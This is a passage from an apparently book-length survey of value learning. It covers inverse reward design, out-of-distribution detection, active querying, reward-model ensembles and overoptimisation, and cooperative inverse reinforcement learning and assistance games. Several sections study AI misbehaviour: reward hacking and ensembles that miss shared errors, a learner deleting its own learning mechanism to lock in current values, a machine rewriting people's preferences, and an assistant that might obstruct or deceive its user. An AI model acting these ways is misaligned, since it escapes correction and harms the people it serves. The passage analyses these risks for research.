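Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. The training grids were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test grid was lava. They measured how often the robot's route touched lava.

In the easiest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one in both versions. With the two sensors, it went to the target that both identified, because nothing in the training environment favoured one sensor over the other.

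The harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the researchers fitted the written reward directly to those numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and target but not lava, the cautious robot still avoided the lava, because some of the reward functions that fitted the training environment happened to penalise the numbers lava produced.

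The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method would probably fail if the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of each square, since no weighted sum of the three is likely to match what the engineer wants. If lava produced exactly the same features as dirt, every candidate reward function would assign them equal reward, and worst-case planning would give the robot no reason to avoid lava. The same limitation kept the coffee-carrying robot from learning about Ada's laptop.

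The robot must also know which environments the designer had in mind, and the model treats her errors as random. The robot can also be too cautious, because it avoids unfamiliar good things along with bad ones. In the table, if lava squares really had a reward of 10, going around them would reduce the total reward by 48. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which raises the separate problem of choosing which question to ask first.

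### What current detectors can do

Most practical systems don't keep a set of explicit hypotheses. They use a trained classifier and try to detect inputs unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular ways of doing this have a basic flaw, because they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution from the training data. Some methods measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose.

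Researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard feature-based method could detect dogs. The method scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them.

To find out how much better such methods could be, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier could not reliably separate the two on difficult sets of images. Keeping only the most useful features raised the detection score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those features, and features that helped detect one kind could make another harder to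 detect. Some detectors do reasonably well on standard tests, but larger models, more data, combining several networks and training on examples of strange inputs did not remove the underlying problem.

The tank parable shows why this matters for inductive ambiguity. A network that has learned only brightness would group a sunny tank with the sunny woods and confidently answer "no tank", so neither kind of detector would flag the picture. Both might flag a picture taken at dusk, when the network is unsure, even if the training set included plenty like it. Even a perfect detector of new inputs wouldn't quite detect ambiguity, since a tank in snow may look new even though every plausible rule gives it the same label.

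Language models can learn to say "I don't know", but usually about facts they are missing. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains models to do this according to how well they know the answer to a question. When the researchers added relevant knowledge to the prompt, the models answered more accurately and made better decisions about when to abstain. The program in the parable, however, already has all the facts about its photographs. It lacks the army's decision about which of two matching patterns the labels were meant to pick out.

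## Choosing questions and measuring a reward model's uncertainty

A machine that detects ambiguity in its training data still has to choose what to ask. In active querying, it starts with a set of candidate reward functions and ranks possible questions by how much it expects the answers to narrow that set or reduce its regret.

### The value of a question

Suppose the robot is considering three reward functions for Ada's drinks and thinks them equally likely.

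| Candidate | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |

It can offer her two drinks and see which she takes. With β = 1, a gap of 4 means that she takes the better one 98 per cent of the time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, value such a question by its expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − [average over the candidates of H(answer if that candidate is true)]

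H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, it is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Ada will choose, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her reward function. A good question is easy for Ada to answer, but the robot can't predict her answer.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Ada's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
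|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee? | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Tea or juice? | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Coffee or juice? | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Tea or an identical cup of tea? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tea with sugar or without? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The robot should ask Ada about tea and coffee, although it is less sure what she would say about tea and juice. She may care more about sugar than about anything else on the list. But no candidate reward function includes sugar, so the formula gives a question about sugar the same value as a choice between two identical cups. The robot will never ask about sugar unless somebody adds a candidate in which it matters.

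If Ada takes the coffee, the probability of candidate A falls to about 1 per cent. The most informative question is now tea or juice, worth 0.27 bits. But as long as there is coffee, no answer would change what the robot should serve, so a robot designed only to reduce its regret would stop asking. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning from comparisons, includes a regret-based criterion by Wilde, Kulić and Smith for machines that need to learn the best behaviour but not the whole reward function. This saves questions only by assuming which situations the machine will face, so if the coffee runs out, the robot won't know whether Ada likes juice.

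### Comparing trajectories

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trajectories, such as two ways of driving a simulated car. Their system generates the trajectories itself and looks for the pair whose answer will remove the most "volume", meaning probability, from the candidate reward functions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that this rule maximizes the smaller of the two possible removals, so the question is useful whichever way the person answers. Sadigh and her colleagues proved a limit on the number of questions the method needs. In simulated driving, the method learned the reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories.

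Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in this rule. For a question with two options, the expected volume removed is

1 − P(a)² − P(b)²

where P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities the robot gives to the two answers. The result is highest when the robot thinks both answers equally likely, and two identical options always achieve that. In the example of Ada's drinks, the identical cups score 0.50, while tea or coffee scores 0.45. The researchers think volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best question is imperfect and usually stops at a more useful one.

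Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four of the researchers' simulated tasks. They also tested both methods on 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. Choosing questions one at a time is not ideal, but the researchers proved that it gains 95 per cent of the information from the best possible sequence if about three times as many questions are asked.

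They also proved that a robot should stop asking when the penalty for each remaining question exceeds the information it is likely to provide. This rule treats all information alike, which is a problem when a few errors matter far more than the rest. Suppose the robot assigns a 1 per cent probability to Ada having a dangerous nut allergy. A question that settled the matter would gain only 0.08 bits, so the robot would ask about coffee and juice first. If the penalty were 0.1 bits per question, it would never ask about nuts. A regret-based ranking could put the allergy first, as long as somebody had included it among the candidates.

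### Comparing reward functions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, ask people to choose between reward functions. In their example, Alice wants a program to book cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the program picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop one, but she forgets about overnight flights, and the program later books one. Ordinary inverse reward design could learn from her reward function only that the $7 flight was the best available, not how she would rank the flights she rejected.

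The active method asks her about those. It offers two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The method chooses these questions by their expected information gain. It can also fix most of the weights and ask her to set the remaining one or two.

The researchers tested this on simulated designers, with a flight-booking task and a grid of objects that the robot should approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, having the designer choose from small random sets of reward functions led to less regret in new environments than having the designer choose from all of them at once. Selecting the questions actively reduced regret much further.

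In another test, the true reward function depended on combinations of features, but the learner considered only weighted sums of single features. Its uncertainty fell, but its regret stayed high. A learner that allowed for combinations did well, even though its questions still involved only weighted sums of single features. Active querying doesn't protect against a set of candidate reward functions that leaves out the true one, and it can make a machine confident in one of those candidates sooner.

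The simulated designers also followed exactly the human model that the learner assumed. Some evidence suggests that real people benefit from smaller design problems. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward function for each environment and then combined the results. On average, this took 51 per cent less time and led to 70 per cent less regret than writing a single function for all the environments. Neither method can discover how much a person cares about something absent from every training environment, such as lava.

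### Learning from a series of tasks

Amin and colleagues studied repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person corrects a machine across many tasks. They also studied the case where the machine chooses the tasks, and proved that it then needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find the person's reward function to within ε, regardless of the number of states. Suppose Ada can stay where she is or go home for good, and the robot can add a known bonus for staying. If she leaves the park when the bonus is 0.1 but stays when it is 0.2, the park is worth between 0.1 and 0.2 less to her than home. As with Amin and Singh's gambles, each demonstration halves the range for every place at once. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them to within 0.01.

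When somebody else chooses the tasks, the machine learns from its mistakes instead of from questions. It keeps a region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at the centre. When it makes a mistake, a person demonstrates the correct behaviour, and the machine discards the part of the region that doesn't fit the demonstration, which is at least half. This limits the number of mistakes, but some are provably unavoidable. With d unknown rewards, an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes on average by choosing tasks that evenly divide the remaining reward functions.

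These theorems assume a person who always acts optimally. The lower limit applies to a machine that must act on every task, whereas a KWIK learner can avoid such mistakes by asking before it acts.

### Disagreement between neural reward models

A neural reward model may have billions of parameters, so nobody can list all the versions that fit a set of comparisons. Researchers instead train a small sample of them, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and treat disagreement between their scores as a sign of uncertainty.

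Approximations that need less computation use a single large network. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles that train only small additions to a shared network, and Monte Carlo dropout, a rough Bayesian method that repeatedly switches off random parts of a network and compares the resulting scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists another family of methods, which optimise a lower confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward.

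Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into one reward. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

Here is how they would rate three imaginary answers, with five models and λ = 0.5.

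| Answer | The five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.52 |
| Bad, but every model overrates it | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging the models' scores lets one mistaken model raise a bad answer above the good one. The other two rules prevent this, but no rule helps when every model makes the same mistake.

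The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Each ensemble had five models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. The gold score never fell as selection became stronger when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it fell when they used the mean and the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

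Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered. These are strong results for a method that takes so little compute, although testing against a gold model can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the smaller models.

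### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human comparisons for two of its three tasks. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models per task. For a given size and task, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the summarising and the dialogue task.

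Ensembles of reward models built on different language models worked best. When such an ensemble selected summaries of Reddit posts, they beat the original policy's summaries 90 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles built on one language model and averaged 85.3 per cent for single reward models. How the researchers combined the scores made little difference. Training several language models from scratch is expensive, however.

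None of the ensembles prevented five failures. For example, about 8 per cent of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness.

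Researchers have since worked out exactly what an ensemble can and can't detect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each model's error into a part that all J models share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent,

variance of the average model's error = shared variance + (individual variance / J)

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

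Suppose both variances are 1. With five models, the error variance is 1.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. With a hundred, they are 1.01 and 0.99. Adding models can't reduce the error variance below 1, and the disagreement contains no information about the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal this error. If every model overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are the same as they would be for an answer that was 3 points better. Detecting the difference requires outside evidence or further assumptions. One stronger judge is not enough, because its mistakes look the same as errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside checks with independent errors would be enough to measure the shared error's variance. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact verifier, where one exists, with a separate judge.

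*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for reward models whose errors are unbiased. When a policy is trained on an ensemble of n such models, its shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many models. But the paper notes that models built on the same base model may develop correlated errors, which a larger ensemble doesn't remove.

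*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals as ways of estimating uncertainty on three sets of human preferences. These methods generally helped to identify which of a reward model's predictions to trust, but none was consistent across datasets and measures. The paper's own method did better. Such results are useful for filtering ordinary predictions, but they are weaker evidence about the unusual outputs a policy finds when it optimises the score.

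Shared errors may also explain why ensembles have been disappointing at choosing questions. In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried using ensemble disagreement to select comparisons for language reward models. Afrin and Shihab report that this did no better than choosing at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because they all started from the same language model.

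### How much of MIRI's demand these methods meet

MIRI wanted a system that would ask few questions, make no critical errors and not assume that future cases resemble past ones. Researchers have made the most progress on asking few questions. If a person's values depend on a short list of known features, one or two dozen well-chosen questions can reveal a lot about those values. The case for choosing questions carefully is much weaker for neural reward models.

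Nobody has achieved zero critical errors without strong assumptions. Information gain doesn't account for how bad an error would be, and a regret-based criterion can account for this only when some candidate predicts the error. Amin and colleagues' lower bound also rules out perfect performance by a learner that must act before it knows enough. KWIK learning can guarantee no errors only if the correct hypothesis is among those it considers.

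Repeated inverse reinforcement learning comes closest to removing the assumption about future cases, because it allows an adversary to choose every task. It still requires that the person's underlying reward function stay the same and that the learner already know which states or features the function can depend on. Neural reward models don't need this information, but their uncertainty estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, which reinforcement learning tends to produce. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, asking people to compare lists with ordinary paragraphs might have exposed one of the reward models' errors, but the models agreed about lists, so choosing questions based on their disagreement would not have led to that comparison.

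## Assistance games: a machine that serves a reward it does not know

In most of the methods so far, a machine first learns a reward function and then maximises it. Its designers decide when the learning stops and how much value to place on asking a question. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines the two stages into a single game, in which the machine has an incentive to learn the reward function because learning helps it maximise the reward.

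"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the robot one permanent goal, which is to maximise a person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Learning improves the robot's knowledge of what the goal requires without changing the goal. The more obvious plan for value alignment is to have the robot watch a person, infer her reward function and adopt it as its own. But people's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and a robot that adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help them.

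The plan also assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Ordinary IRL doesn't allow for such teaching or questions.

### The rules of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has two players, a human and a robot. It works like a Markov decision process, except that each player has a separate set of actions. The game also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the reward in state s when the human takes action a_H, the robot takes action a_R and the true parameter is θ.

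At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward R. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which would reveal θ. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither has to be added as a separate objective.

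Cooperative games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, but here only one player has private information, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem for a single agent, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so Ada's road, with three places and two candidate reward functions, would have six.

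It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief (its probability distribution over θ), so the robot doesn't need a record of how it reached that belief. But the result applies to two players who agree on their policies before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality".

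### Paperclips and staples

The main example is a two-move game in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

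Suppose she ignores the robot and makes whatever she values most. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so it should plan for the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

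Now let θ be 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more.

| She makes | Value now | The robot makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each costs her 0.02 now and brings in 4.1 more later. To find out when this pays, compare the totals for any θ. Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. She is indifferent at

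92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446

92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554

When θ is between these values, she should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its responses when she does, because the average θ in that range is still 0.5.

So even when a robot expects an expert who ignores it, acting like that expert isn't always the best way to teach it. One example is enough to prove this, although the gain in this one is small, with the total rising from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ.

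The benefit was clearer in a navigation experiment. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot inferred her reward function by maximum entropy IRL, then started from a random square and acted alone. An expert demonstrator headed for the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

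φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) counts the features along the path, φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with her reward function, and η sets how much she cares about teaching. In the paper's example, this led her to visit both good areas.

The experiment used 500 random reward parameters, with 3 features and with 10. Teaching led to significantly lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards in both cases. It worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path. The teacher was a program built to suit the robot's algorithm, so the experiment shows how much teaching can help but not whether people would teach this way.

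### Why such a machine keeps its learning mechanism

Soares worried that a learner that currently rates animatronics highly might delete its own learning mechanism. Suppose such a machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to animatronics being worth 10 and real happy people 0, and 40 per cent to the reverse. It can wait for a label that will settle the question, or delete its learning mechanism and start building animatronics.

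If the machine treats its current ratings as its goal, building animatronics is worth 6 and making people happy is worth 4. Deleting the mechanism is worth 6, because the machine would then build animatronics. If it waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will build animatronics and a 40 per cent chance that it will make people happy instead. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, so the machine deletes the mechanism.

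Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already described a learner that would decide differently. It judges each possible future by the beliefs about value that it would be entitled to hold in that future:

value of an action = [sum over futures h of P(h | action) × (sum over utility functions U of P(U | h) × U(h))]

A utility function plays the part of a reward function here, but it scores a whole history of actions and observations.

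| How the machine judges its options | Delete the mechanism, build animatronics | Wait for the label, then build what it favours |
|---|---|---|
| By its current ratings | 6 | 5.2 |
| By Dewey's rule | 6 | 10 |

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives a more everyday example. A drone has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. It currently rates both places equally, so accepting a small loss to find out where the customer is looks like a waste. Finding out looks worthwhile only if the drone takes into account what it will know afterwards.

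According to the post, the inner sum in Dewey's formula is itself a function of the history. Dewey's learner therefore has one fixed utility function from the start, and what looks like a change of values is new information about how to satisfy that function. A CIRL robot's goal is also fixed. It is always the human's reward under the true θ, so new evidence can only help the robot choose a better way to reach it. If the evidence takes no time or resources to get and the robot interprets it correctly, having it never lowers the robot's expected reward.

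This answers Soares's example well, but it has limits. A machine that was certain about the animatronics would expect no benefit from the label, and would have a reason to delete the mechanism if it caused any delay. The machine also has no reason to doubt its rule for interpreting evidence, and Soares and Fallenstein expected an uncertain agent to protect that rule even if the rule was wrong. It is a separate question whether the same reasoning would lead a machine to accept being switched off.

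Whether the machine would manipulate people also depends on that rule. One test in the post is whether the machine would press a magic button that rewrote people's brains. It would if the rule counted people's later approval as evidence of value however it came about. CIRL rules this out by fixing θ before the game starts, so the robot can learn what the human wants but cannot change it. Because this is an assumption about people, CIRL excludes the problem Soares worried about, a machine that makes its operator easier to please, but does not solve it.

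Approximation is another difficulty, since no real machine can add up all possible futures. A learner that looks only N steps ahead can do better by its own standards if it changes itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, so that it keeps serving the same end date. A comment on the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after that. In two years he will start worrying about repayment and spoil the plan, unless he can stop his future self from worrying. The post offers no general solution and expresses doubt that Dewey's learner keeps its good properties in any form a computer could run.

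### Solving larger games

The coordinator described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has to consider every rule it could give the human, where a rule assigns an action to each of her possible goals. With three possible actions and six possible goals, there are 3⁶, or 729, such rules at each step, and each additional goal triples the number.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to plan without listing every rule the human might use to choose an action based on her goal. A Bellman update is the basic step in planning backwards from the end of a problem. When the algorithm reaches a given step, it has already worked out how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows her own goal, so the algorithm can calculate her best action for each possible goal directly and ignore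 the rest. Replacing the best action with a Boltzmann choice lets the same method handle a person who makes mistakes.

In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

In the solutions to these games, the person's actions show the robot what she wants. In one game, she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which goes into both. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, even though she needs bread, because bread also goes into the soup and might mislead the robot. A person who ignored the robot would pick any useful ingredient. In games with three ingredients, a robot that expected her to do so made the wrong dish up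 to half the time, while the CIRL pair always made the right one.

The advantage depends heavily on how the human behaves. With four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time if she taught the robot, even if she sometimes made mistakes. If she ignored the robot, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when she was otherwise rational and about 40 per cent when she wasn't. People did seem to teach in a small pilot study by Malik and colleagues, who describe it as very preliminary.

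In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues had earlier built a CIRL solution on models from cognitive science. The human is pedagogic, meaning she chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets her actions with this in mind. In another cooking game with four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), such pairs made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under standard IRL. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

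An assistance game can have several equally good solutions. A person might press a blue button to ask for the blue object and a red button for the red one, or the other way round, and either code works if the person and the robot both use it. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, but the mathematics doesn't favour it, so a robot could solve the game perfectly and still misunderstand its user.

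### Ten to the four hundredth possible houses

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a player build a house from blocks in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the player can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them 1 point, and each mistake loses them 1.

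They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much adjustment, their best version of PPO built 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own correct blocks. The researchers warn that with this reward, the task is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the player from placing blocks.

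Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. The search requires a value for each move and a prediction of what happens next, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and searches using those predictions. With the same simulated player, it built 27 per cent of the house and saved the player 42 of about 200 actions.

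The simulated player is a model of a human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people. Models based on nearly optimal play predicted people's actions badly and worked far too fast, finishing at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well but fell behind people's pace, probably because small errors built up. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 44 per cent in five minutes.

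They then used it to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict players' actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

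Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the wrong blocks, it would remove the others.

These results make it hard to argue that assistance games can work only with a handful of goals. They provide less evidence about how the approach compares with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test because it is hard to judge a single step to the left or right. More importantly for value loading, the training needed a large set of example goals and an exact rule for scoring progress towards each one. Both are easy to supply for houses, but MIRI started from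 the premise that nobody could write them down for human values.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to supply them for language models. Developers would collect task descriptions, have one model play a user with one of the tasks, and have another judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge, which has read the description. This would remove one reason to deceive users. But the assistant would then be maximising the judge's verdict, and Gao and colleagues' experiments show that optimising a learned score too far can worsen performance on the objective it stands in for.

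### What fast algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, proved some for a simpler game that repeats over T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds. The players start without a shared code, so they have to develop one as they go. The researchers measure success by

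assistance regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward the players earned)

With α set to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their algorithms limit the growth of this regret to about T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least 63 per cent of what the best pair of policies would have earned. If the players agree in advance on how the human's actions will encode instructions, the regret grows only about as fast as √T. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after a million rounds is then 0.001 instead of 0.03.

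Even a small game has too many pairs of policies to search. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a set of rules, each of which matches a human action with a response. A new rule helps less when the set already has more useful rules. This property is called submodularity, and mathematicians have efficient methods for problems that have it.

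Those methods guarantee at most 63 per cent, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check (RP = NP). This limit concerns the hardest games, so an assistant could still do much better in ordinary ones.

The guarantees depend on three conditions that matter for value loading. The human must also follow a fairly complicated algorithm. The assistant learns the true reward after every round, which CIRL's robot never does. The sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. The researchers show that what an assistant can learn is fundamentally limited if preferences may depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant could influence what people want.

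### Getting the message in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

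Suppose she wants A, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she does. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants A would certainly place a block at the side, and someone who wants B would do so half the time, because the order doesn't matter. If b is the initial probability of A, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

which is one third when b is 0.2.

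| She places a block | Probability of A afterwards | The robot places a block | Finished shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 1/3 | On top | B |
| On top | 0 | At the side | B |

Whenever b starts below one third, she gets the wrong shape whatever she does, even if the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot goes a step further and considers how she would act if she were trying to guide an IRL robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If she wanted B, she would place her block on top, because that would leave no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean A, so the robot completes A, however unlikely it had thought that shape was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible because she can always steer it to her goal, a narrower meaning of the word than MIRI's.

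They prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game exactly if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the numbers of actions. But the paperclip game already breaks both conditions, since she has three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and at 0.49 the useful signal reduces her reward by 0.02. The result is even further from covering the Minecraft game, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and about 20,000 actions.

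The method can also fail with someone who isn't trying to teach. If she wants B and happens to start with the block at the side, the robot will confidently finish A, whereas the ordinary IRL robot would have got it right. Other researchers have raised this kind of objection, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even when its model of her is inaccurate, their robot responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. That seems a fair defence for a task she can repeat, because she will soon learn to put the block on top, but it doesn't help her the first time.

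## Whether reward uncertainty makes a machine accept shutdown

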